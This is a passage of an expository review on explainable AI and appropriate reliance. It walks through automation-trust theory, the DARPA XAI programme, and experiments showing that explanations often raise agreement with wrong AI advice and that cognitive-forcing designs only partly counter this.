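# From explaining AI advice to supporting good decisions: appropriate reliance and evaluative AI

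## What explanations were expected to do before 2020

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. Much of it concerns decision-support software, which proposes a diagnosis, a credit decision or an investigative lead to a person who has the final say. Modern systems learn from data how to produce such proposals, and their calculations are usually too large for anyone to follow. Researchers therefore built displays that give reasons along with the answer, hoping that people who saw the reasons would accept good advice and reject bad advice.

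From about 2019, experiments cast doubt on that hope, and researchers began to change their goals and designs. Some tried to measure whether people rely on AI at the right moments. Others built interfaces that make people think before they accept an answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed "evaluative AI", decision support that gives evidence for and against each option and need not recommend one. All of this work responds to an expectation that formed before 2020 and came largely from older research on automation.

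### One person, one piece of advice, four outcomes

In nearly all the experiments in this field, a person looks at a case, such as a patient's record or a loan application. An AI system proposes an answer (the "advice" or "recommendation"), which is sometimes wrong. The person then makes a decision, which the researchers score against the known correct answer.

If the question has only two possible answers, there are four outcomes. The table gives invented numbers for 100 cases. The AI is right in 80 of them, and the same person working without it would be right in 70.

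| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | 72 (correct decision) | 8 (underreliance) | 80 |
| **Advice is wrong** | 14 (overreliance) | 6 (correct decision) | 20 |

Reliance is what a person does with the advice. Here the person followed it in 86 cases. Overreliance means following wrong advice, which happened in 14 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong. Underreliance means rejecting right advice, which happened in 8 of the 80 cases where it was right. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong advice and acting on the difference. Following the advice in 86 cases is not evidence of appropriate reliance, because someone could follow it in all 100 without looking at the cases.

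Together the person and the AI made 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Researchers call performance complementary only when the pair does better than either alone. When there are two possible answers, the pair gains one correct decision over the AI alone each time the person rejects a wrong answer from the AI, and loses one each time the person rejects a right answer. The pair therefore beats the AI only if the person rejects more wrong answers than right ones. In the table, the person rejected 6 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Beating the AI becomes harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake.

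An explanation could raise the total of 78 correct decisions without helping the person judge the advice. If it only made the AI more persuasive, the person might follow 78 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Correct decisions would rise to 80, but overreliance would also rise, from 14 cases to 18, and the person would be close to copying the AI. Researchers wanted explanations to expose the AI's mistakes so that the pair would do better than the AI alone. If the person rejected 14 wrong answers instead of 6 and treated the right ones as before, the pair would make 86 correct decisions, compared with the AI's 80.

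In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that much of the later work builds on, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A person who trusts a machine expects it to help them achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and operators who are confident in their own skill tend to work by hand if they also distrust the machine. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often people decide to rely on the machine. More than twenty years later, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, still found researchers confusing the two.

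### Misuse, disuse and misplaced trust

Researchers who studied automation in cockpits and factories had already seen both kinds of error. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named them misuse and disuse, terms that are still used. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms.

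Designers who overlook how rare a hazard is can build alarms that are mostly false. If a hypothetical hazard occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every hazard but also sounds in 2 per cent of safe checks, the operator will hear about 20 false alarms for each true one. Ignoring the alarm then becomes a fairly sensible habit, but it means missing the real hazard when one occurs. Parasuraman and Riley partly blamed designers and managers who automate tasks without regard for the effect on human performance. They called this "abuse" and argued that it can encourage both misuse and disuse.

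Lee and See collected cases of each error. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

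Lee and See argued that people's trust in a system often fails to match what it can do. People misuse a system when they trust it too much and disuse it when they trust it too little. Lee and See called a good match "calibration". But overall calibration is not enough for the setting in the table, because a person who correctly believes that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time still does not know which answers are wrong. To reject one recommendation and accept the next, that person needs trust that rises and falls with the system's capability from moment to moment, which Lee and See called "temporal specificity".

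Lee and See advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They suggested, among other things, showing the automation's past performance, simplifying its algorithms, and revealing intermediate results in a form that operators can follow. They even thought that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes serve people better than a more reliable one that nobody understands. Their advice reflected the idea, well before the rise of modern machine learning, that understanding how a machine works leads people to rely on it properly.

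### The reasoning behind explainable AI

That idea became a large research programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the goal of systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Early AI programs reasoned with logical rules and could print a trace of their steps as an explanation, but they were expensive to build and broke down in messy real situations. The methods that replaced them learned from data and performed far better, but left no readable trace.

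DARPA had in mind users such as intelligence analysts. An algorithm searches a large amount of data and recommends items for the analyst to investigate. The analyst has to weed out many false alarms and work out whether each remaining item supports or contradicts the hypotheses under study. DARPA expected effective explanations to help greatly with both tasks.

Why should they? The expectation rests on a chain of four premises, which the literature seldom sets out in full:

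1. The person reads the explanation.
2. The person understands it.
3. The person can judge from it whether the AI's answer in this particular case is sound.
4. The person acts on that judgement, and follows or rejects the advice accordingly.

For an explanation to improve a decision, the person has to read it, understand it, and act on any doubts it raises. A doctor with a full waiting room may skip the explanation, or read it and misunderstand it. Someone may doubt the AI's answer and go along with it anyway.

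The third premise is the most important, and it is easy to take for granted. An explanation can accurately describe how a system reached a wrong answer without giving any clue that the answer is wrong. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha illustrate the programme's aim with a picture classifier. Existing systems output "This is a cat (p = 0.93)". A future system also lists the animal's fur, whiskers and claws, and the user concludes, "I know when to trust you." But a fox has fur, whiskers and claws too. If the system mistook a fox for a cat, it could give the same reasons, and only a user who could already recognise a fox would catch the error.

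Gunning and Aha describe a model in which an explanation shapes the user's mental model of the system, meaning the user's idea of how it works and where it fails. A better mental model should improve task performance and lead to appropriate trust. Evaluators for the DARPA program planned to measure each stage separately, along with users' satisfaction with the explanations, and to compare users who received explanations with users who did not. Gunning and Aha wrote that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked. Even so, eleven teams developed explainable systems and only one studied the psychology of explanation.

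Looking back, Miller says the original assumption behind decision support was that people would consider the recommendations they were given and follow them when they should. In practice, people often ignored the recommendations or followed them blindly. Explanations were proposed to fix both problems, so the same explanation was supposed to make people accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

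What this display looks like varies. Consider a system that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan.

- **A feature-based explanation** shows how much each piece of information about the applicant pushed the system towards its answer. The screen might have a row of bars, with a long one for steady income pointing towards "will repay" and a shorter one for two missed payments pointing the other way.
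- **An example-based explanation** shows similar cases from the past. The loan officer might see three earlier applicants with much the same income and debts, and whether each of them repaid.
- **A confidence score** is a number beside the answer, such as "will repay, 87%".

Researchers disagree about whether a confidence score is an explanation. Gunning and Aha's illustration shows it as part of the existing systems that lacked explanations. A score gives no reasons, but it is directly relevant to the third premise. If the scores are accurate, answers marked 60 per cent are wrong more often than answers marked 95 per cent, and a person can use that difference without understanding the model. With bars or past cases, the person has to work out how likely a mistake is.

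### Early signs that explanations raise trust whatever their quality

Some of the evidence against the chain was available from the start. Lee and See reported that trust often depends on surface features of a display that have no obvious link to what the system can do. People trusted a website more when it had cool colours, a balanced layout, a street address or photographs of the organisation. In one aviation study, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. An explanation is also added to a display, and it too might gain people's trust by looking competent.

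Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, observed this among seven clinicians, none a specialist in balance disorders. The clinicians entered the details of fictional patients into a prototype, which suggested a diagnosis for each. The researchers had written the diagnoses and made half of them wrong, choosing conditions that shared some symptoms or test results with the true one. They told the participants that the system could make mistakes. Four participants saw a fuller explanation, which listed the patient's history, symptoms and examination results as the facts behind the diagnosis. The other three saw only the examination results.

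The clinicians who saw the fuller explanation accepted 11 of 15 wrong diagnoses and rejected 1 of 13 right ones. Those who saw the shorter one accepted 7 of 12 wrong diagnoses and rejected 3 of 12 right ones. Overall accuracy was almost the same, with 16 of 28 decisions correct in the first group and 14 of 24 in the second. Clinicians who saw more detail agreed with the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were not visibly better at telling the two apart. Trust ratings rose for three of the four participants with the fuller explanation and for one of the three with the shorter.

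The result is striking because the fuller explanation only repeated facts that the clinicians had just typed in. Yet one participant took it as proof that the system was matching the patient's details against medical knowledge, and another gave in, saying "The system knows more than me". Confidence scores made little difference. Participants agreed with 21 of 26 diagnoses marked with high confidence and 18 of 26 marked with low. Ignoring the scores did no harm here, because the researchers had given high and low scores to equal numbers of right and wrong diagnoses.

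The study by Bussone and colleagues had seven participants and no statistical tests, so it can only suggest a pattern. Two of the four participants given the fuller explanation and one of the three given the shorter one accepted every diagnosis they saw, so one or two people could have changed the totals considerably. The study also had no group without explanations, so it only compares more detail with less.

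Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked whether an explanation needs any content. They took the idea from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let them go first. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94 per cent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent if the researcher gave the empty reason of having to make copies.

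Eiband and colleagues applied this to a mock nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third saw real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and nutritional values and how certain a recommendation was. At the end of the session, 2 of 10 people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of 10 who saw empty explanations and 10 of 10 who saw real ones.

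Earlier, while participants were choosing the meals, the app had recommended salad for lunch. Nobody without an explanation chose it, compared with four of ten who saw empty explanations and four of ten who saw real ones. The evidence of overreliance is weakened by the fact that the recommendation was not plainly wrong, since the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would slow her progress too much. The groups were also small and the stakes low. Still, an explanation with no content was enough to persuade some participants to choose a meal they knew she disliked. Eiband and colleagues concluded that experiments should compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, since otherwise nobody can tell whether an effect came from an explanation's content or its mere presence.

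## 2019 to 2021: experiments in which explanations raised agreement with wrong advice

Eiband and colleagues had found that even an empty explanation could win people's trust, but their study was small and its advice was not plainly wrong. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published larger experiments, some of which had circulated as drafts since 2018, and scored decisions against known answers. People who saw explanations mostly caught no more of the AI's mistakes than people who did not, and in several experiments they caught fewer.

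### Higher accuracy through more agreement

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Each worker judged 20 reviews, at 5 cents a review plus a bonus for correct answers, and each condition had 80 workers. Workers without help were right 51.1 per cent of the time, about as good as guessing. The AI, a simple classifier that adds up weights for individual words, was right 87 per cent of the time.

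Workers who saw only the AI's answer were right 61.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 72.5 per cent among workers who also saw a heatmap, a feature-based explanation that shaded the ten words that most influenced the AI's answer. It was 69.7 per cent among those given an example-based explanation, which showed one similar genuine review and one similar fake.

Accuracy also rose without explanations, so this result is weaker evidence for them than it looks. Another group saw no explanation, only a statement that the AI was about 87 per cent accurate, and reached 74.6 per cent accuracy. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that agreeing with it more often was enough to raise their scores, and every group would have scored 87 per cent by copying it.

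Lai and Tan also tested a fake heatmap, which shaded the same number of words at random. Workers followed the AI in 73.4 per cent of cases with the random heatmap and 78.7 per cent with the real one, so the real heatmap's content had some effect. But both rates were significantly higher than with the answer alone, which means that even shading unrelated to the AI's reasoning raised agreement. Falsely telling workers that the AI was right only half the time also raised agreement.

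Workers shown the real heatmap followed the AI in 78.7 per cent of cases and were right in 72.5 per cent. Because the task has only two possible answers, they must have followed about 79 per cent of the AI's right answers and about 74 per cent of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan found that workers followed right answers more often than wrong ones in all five conditions they compared, but the difference was statistically significant in only two, one of which was the random heatmap.

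The original reasoning assumed that a person could tell from an explanation whether an answer was sound. These workers could not recognise a fake review on their own, so they had little basis for judging the shaded words.

### Explanations that gave little sign of when to rely on the AI

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, pointed out that explanations in the hotel experiment had raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and they wanted a task in which the AI had less of an advantage. Mechanical Turk workers saw eight facts about a person from 1994 US census data, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Beside each fact was the proportion of people sharing it who earned that much. In the conditions relevant here, workers gave their own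 answer, then saw the AI's and chose between the two. Workers on their own were right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the AI.

In the first experiment, half of the 72 workers saw the AI's confidence score for each case. These workers switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was high. The other workers switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence.

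In the second experiment, nine new workers saw a feature-based explanation, drawn as bars. They switched about as often as workers who saw neither bars nor confidence scores, and were no more selective about when they switched. The bars could reasonably have been expected to help, because when an AI is unsure, often no single fact stands out, and an unclear chart might make a person more cautious. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the comparison groups were just as small, and the effect of the confidence scores was still large enough to detect.

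Even the confidence scores did not make the final decisions more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the workers, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. The original chain of reasoning does not account for the possibility that a person may rightly doubt an answer but have no better one.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers how likely criminal defendants were to be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial, and 732 workers how likely borrowers were to default. Each worker estimated the risk in 40 real cases, in steps of 10 per cent. Some had no help, some saw an algorithm's risk score, and others saw the score with an explanation listing the facts that had notably raised or lowered it.

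Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the square of its distance from the actual outcome. Someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.75, and a perfect forecaster would score 1.

| | Person alone | Person with risk score | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release before trial** | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 |
| **Loans** | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

Adding explanations made no significant difference to the middle column. Green and Chen also measured how much the score changed people's predictions from those made without it, and whether it changed them more when the algorithm's prediction was better. With explanations, people relied more on the algorithm when its predictions were better in the loan cases, but more when they were worse in the pretrial cases. The loan result was the only favourable one among ten combinations of display and task.

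The test was demanding because a sensible estimate of a 30 per cent risk of default gets a poor mark whenever the borrower defaults, and no explanation could help people foresee bad luck. In both tasks, people did best when they saw no explanation and made their own prediction before seeing the score. Buçinca and colleagues took up that idea in 2021 as a way to make people think.

### Understanding a model and missing its mistakes

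People may not have understood the explanations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured understanding directly in four experiments with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model, which multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some workers could see those amounts, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but for nearly all the apartments it predicted the same price in every condition.

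In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see inside the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they had evidently understood it. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with an opaque eight-feature model followed theirs, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting their model's predicted price.

The last apartment was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see inside the model were shown that figure, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices nearer the US average, gave the same result.

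The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model. It came back in the fourth, with 800 people, but seeing inside the model made no significant difference when a message on screen pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers concluded that the model's numbers had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

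People can understand a model and still fail to judge whether a particular answer is sound. The evidence for harm comes largely from two invented apartments, so it is narrower than the size of the study suggests. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who could see the model's internals did not differ significantly from those who could not in how far they departed from its price.

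### Complementary performance as the bar

By 2020 many papers had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed them and found the weakness of the hotel experiment almost everywhere. People did better with the AI than without it, but the AI would have done better still with no person involved. These are four of their examples:

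| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake reviews** | 51.1% correct | 87.0% correct | 74.6% correct |
| **Predicting income** | 65% correct | 75% correct | 73% correct |
| **Judging nutrition** | 46% correct | 75% correct | 74% correct |
| **Pricing homes** | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

Bansal and colleagues argued that researchers should aim for complementary performance instead, mainly because a developer who wants accuracy has no reason to pair a person with an AI that does better by itself. They also wanted to measure the final decision directly, because easier substitutes, such as asking people to guess the AI's answer, can lead researchers to choose the wrong design. Complementary performance matters less where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, since the person is then there for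 reasons other than accuracy.

The researchers chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. This leaves more room for each to correct the other and makes blindly following the AI unlikely to give the best result. They reasoned that if explanations could not help under these conditions, explanations would be even less likely to help where one partner was much better than the other.

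In two of the tasks, people decided whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative. In pilot tests they were right on about 87 per cent of the beer reviews and 85 per cent of the book reviews, and the researchers picked 50 reviews of each kind so that the AI would be right on 84 per cent. The third task used 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions like those in the US law school admission test. People scored 67 per cent on these in the pilot, and the AI scored 65 per cent.

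The researchers recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Workers learned after every answer whether they had been right. In the review tasks they earned an extra bonus for passing 90 per cent, which they could not do by copying the AI. Besides a group with no AI, there were four kinds of display:

- **Confidence only.** The AI's answer and its confidence score.
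- **One-sided explanation.** The same, plus the reasons for the AI's answer. In the review tasks these were highlighted words or phrases.
- **Two-sided explanation.** The same, plus the reasons for the next most likely answer, in a second colour.
- **Adaptive explanation.** One-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it was not.

In the review tasks, software called LIME estimated which words had influenced the AI most. Some workers instead saw words highlighted by a researcher, to test whether better explanations would help. No software could produce sensible explanations for the law school questions, so a researcher wrote short arguments for the answer choices, including the wrong ones.

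Every group with AI help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time, the AI 84 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89 per cent. People who also saw the one-sided explanation were right 88 per cent of the time. None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over the confidence score in any of the three tasks, and the hand-picked highlights did no better than the software's.

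These averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, people who saw a one-sided explanation agreed with the AI more often than the confidence-only group did, whether it was right or wrong. They were therefore more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so a gain of one percentage point in accuracy on the 42 would cancel out a loss of about five points on the 8. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss a sizeable rise in overreliance.

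The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, workers who saw the one-sided explanation were about 5 per cent more accurate than the confidence-only group. Most workers could spot the AI's mistakes on the books without help, and the researchers suggest that they learned to discount it after seeing it make obvious errors. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of workers on the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent on the law school questions.

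The adaptive explanation was based on a pilot in which people followed wrong answers less often if they also saw the case for the alternative. It made people agree less with the AI when the AI's confidence was low, but their final accuracy stayed the same. To be more accurate, people who doubted the AI still had to work out the right answer themselves, and they also had to catch the occasional mistake that the AI made with high confidence.

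One reason the explanations added so little is that the confidence score was already very informative. On both kinds of review, 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes fell in the half of the cases where it was less confident. The experiment therefore shows that explanations added nothing measurable to a good confidence score. It does not show whether they would have helped people who saw only the AI's answer.

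The written comments suggest another reason. The original reasoning assumed that people would use an explanation to judge the advice, but few of these workers described doing that. Of the 138 who said in the analysed comments that they had used the explanations, only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 had used the highlights to get through the text faster.

People still liked some of the explanations. On the beer task, 70 per cent of those who saw hand-picked adaptive highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. A designer relying on these ratings would have chosen the highlights, even though they did not improve accuracy.

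### Clinicians and simulated advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested clinicians choosing drugs rather than online workers judging beer reviews. The 220 participants, most of them psychiatrists, prescribed antidepressants in the US. They chose drugs for imaginary patients in 17 scenarios, 5 without advice and 12 with it. Their scores came from the ratings of five specialists, who had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0).

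The researchers wrote the supposed AI recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Some came with no explanation and some with an empty one, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Others came with either a feature-based explanation, which listed four items from the patient's history, or the prescribing rules that applied to the patient.

Overall, the clinicians scored no better with advice (0.356 on average) than without it (0.357), although they would have scored 0.667 by always taking the top recommendation. Correct advice raised their average to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement, but wrong advice significantly lowered it to 0.299.

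| Wrong advice with | Average score |
|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 0.298 |
| **Empty explanation** | 0.311 |
| **Feature-based explanation** | 0.262 |
| **Prescribing rules** | 0.327 |

Jacobs and colleagues stress that clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation. That score was significantly lower than their score without any advice, but not significantly lower than their score when the same kind of wrong advice came without an explanation. Only the second comparison isolates any harm done by the explanation. The data show that wrong advice misled clinicians and that explanations did not protect them, but they are only weak evidence that feature-based explanations made matters worse.

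### Contrary findings and doubts about the experiments

The accuracy gains in the earlier papers were real, even if they came from persuasion. In the hotel experiment, the heatmap raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. People affected by the decisions may reasonably care more about accuracy than about whether the decision-maker could tell good advice from bad. But the gain depends on the AI being better than the decision-maker, and the explanation does not indicate when it is not.

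There is also little evidence that explanations made people more confident. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that people were slightly more confident with an AI's help than without it, but that adding explanations did not raise their confidence further. The clinicians in the antidepressant study were about equally confident whether they had right advice, wrong advice or none. If explanations increase agreement with wrong advice, they seem to do so without making people noticeably more confident in the decision.

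Most of the participants were online workers with little at stake. Green and Chen warn that their results do not show how real judges or loan officers behave, and Bansal and colleagues say the same about experts in high-stakes fields such as medicine. Someone who earns a few cents per answer has good reason to hurry, while a judge who has to defend a ruling may read an explanation more carefully and know enough to see what is wrong with it. But busy professionals hurry too, and unlike the workers who judged the beer and book reviews, they seldom find out right away whether they were correct.

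The AI systems were often artificial as well. Jacobs and colleagues scripted theirs, and told the clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model so that they wouldn't form a view of the AI's accuracy. A doctor who used one real system for months might learn where it tends to fail. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many cases in which their AI was unsure, which lowered its accuracy from 84 per cent to 75. Frequent errors give researchers more mistakes to study, but people may be less watchful with a system that is nearly always right.

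### Giving up right answers for wrong ones: a 2026 experiment

A person who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only the cases in which the AI changed a person's answer. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The participants answered, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. The AI's answer came with a feature-based explanation for 102 of them and without one for the other 98. The AI was normally right 98 per cent of the time, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it right on only half the cars.

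On average across the 12 cars, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The AI's advice therefore did slightly more harm than good, which is not surprising since half of it was wrong. The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was 0.105, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. That is too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of 200.

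Matschak and colleagues rely on less direct evidence. After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible they held it for the outcome. People who had seen explanations rated the AI as somewhat more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and people who gave higher ratings on those two measures tended to give up more of their right answers. When the researchers controlled for both ratings, people who found the AI more transparent tended to give up fewer right answers. The researchers conclude that explanations help people examine advice but also encourage them to defer to it.

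This account is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it. The researchers randomized the explanations but not trust or feelings of responsibility, which they measured only after the decisions. People who had often switched to the AI's answer may have justified switching by later rating the AI as competent.

People who found the AI more transparent switched to its answer more often, whether that answer was right or wrong. Transparency's overall association with giving up right answers (0.173) was almost identical to its association with correcting wrong ones (0.174), although the researchers also argue that transparency affects harmful switches more than helpful ones.

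## Making people think before they accept advice: cognitive forcing from 2021

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, few people described using explanations to check the AI's reasoning. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) offered a reason for this and a remedy. Evaluating an explanation takes effort, which people tend to avoid. They form a general rule about whether and when to follow the AI, such as "it is usually right", instead of examining each explanation. Someone with such a rule may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever the explanation contains.

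If that is correct, better explanations will do little good, because people do not read them closely enough to notice the improvement. Buçinca and colleagues therefore kept the explanations the same and changed when and how people saw the advice.

### Fast thinking and the medical time-out

The diagnosis draws on dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised. The theory distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 1 uses shortcuts, or heuristics, which handle most daily decisions well but go wrong in predictable ways. System 2 is more careful, but people use it sparingly because it takes time and effort. Experts also rely on fast thinking, since much of their skill consists of recognising familiar patterns quickly.

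Experts' mental shortcuts, or heuristics, sometimes fail. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), researchers have identified thirty types of failed heuristic in emergency medicine. One is confirmation bias, in which a doctor looks for evidence that supports a diagnosis but not for evidence against it. Doctors who make such errors often already have the knowledge they need, so teaching them more medicine would not help.

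Medical researchers responded with cognitive forcing, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick judgement. A doctor might have to go through a checklist, pause for a "diagnostic time-out" or explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias in advance. But *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors' views on AI support, cites a 2014 controlled trial in which Sherbino and colleagues found forcing strategies ineffective against diagnostic bias.

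### An experiment with pictures of meals

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on 199 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing at random would get the first choice right about 10 per cent of the time and both right about 1 per cent.

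The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It found the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested removing the one with the next most carbohydrate, which was a low-carbohydrate food. A feature-based explanation gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of four possible replacements. The screen also listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a careful person could notice if one, such as rice, was missing.

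Two plain designs showed the suggestion and the explanation straight away. One of them added the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure. Three other designs used forcing:

- **On demand.** The suggestion stayed hidden unless the person clicked a button to see it.
- **Update.** The person made both choices alone, then saw the suggestion and could change them. Green and Chen had already found that people predicted best when they made their own prediction first.
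- **Wait.** A message announced that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

In a sixth condition, people had no AI. Each participant worked under one or two of the six conditions and judged 12 scored meals in each. In the conditions with an AI, it was wrong on 3 of the 12 meals.

| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All meals:** right ingredient removed | 42% | 56% | 57% |
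| **All meals:** both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| **AI wrong:** followed it on the ingredient to remove | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| **AI wrong:** right ingredient removed | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **AI wrong:** both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The "no AI" figures in the last two rows come from people who judged the same meals without seeing the wrong suggestion. Nearly half of them picked the right ingredient, compared with 8 per cent of those who saw the wrong suggestion with a plain explanation. Cognitive forcing raised the 8 per cent to 27 per cent, a large improvement that still recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Even with forcing, people followed the wrong suggestion almost half the time.

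Over all the meals, performance did not differ significantly between forcing and plain explanations. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with plain explanations and about 67 per cent with forcing. This loss on the 9 meals where the AI was right roughly cancelled out the gain from forcing on the 3 where it was wrong.

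These figures also show why people with AI help were less accurate than the AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time. They often picked the wrong ingredient when the AI had the right one. Buçinca and colleagues partly blame overreliance, but following wrong advice cannot make a person less accurate than the AI. Making people more reluctant to follow advice does not help them choose correctly when the AI is right.

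The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over another. It also does not show whether forcing made people examine the explanations, as intended, or just made them rely more on their own judgement.

### Liking, trust and the enjoyment of thinking

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the designs that made them think. Participants rated each design from 1 to 5 and found forcing significantly more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less with forcing (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant.

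The trade-off is clearer in the correlations, where people who liked a system more and trusted its suggestions more did worse when the AI was wrong. This is partly to be expected with any design, because people who trust an AI are more likely to follow its mistakes. The correlation does not show that forcing itself reduced trust.

Buçinca and colleagues also examined whether the benefits depended on need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Earlier studies had found that people with a high need for cognition gain more from complex software features. The researchers used four questions to measure this trait and divided their participants into a high and a low half.

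Enjoying thinking did not protect people from bad advice. With plain explanations, people who enjoy thinking more followed 77 per cent of the AI's wrong suggestions. Those who enjoy it less followed 50 per cent, although they made more mistakes of their own. Cognitive forcing helped the first group more. When the AI was wrong, the share of meals with both choices right rose from 2 to 11 per cent in that group, a statistically significant gain. In the second group it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

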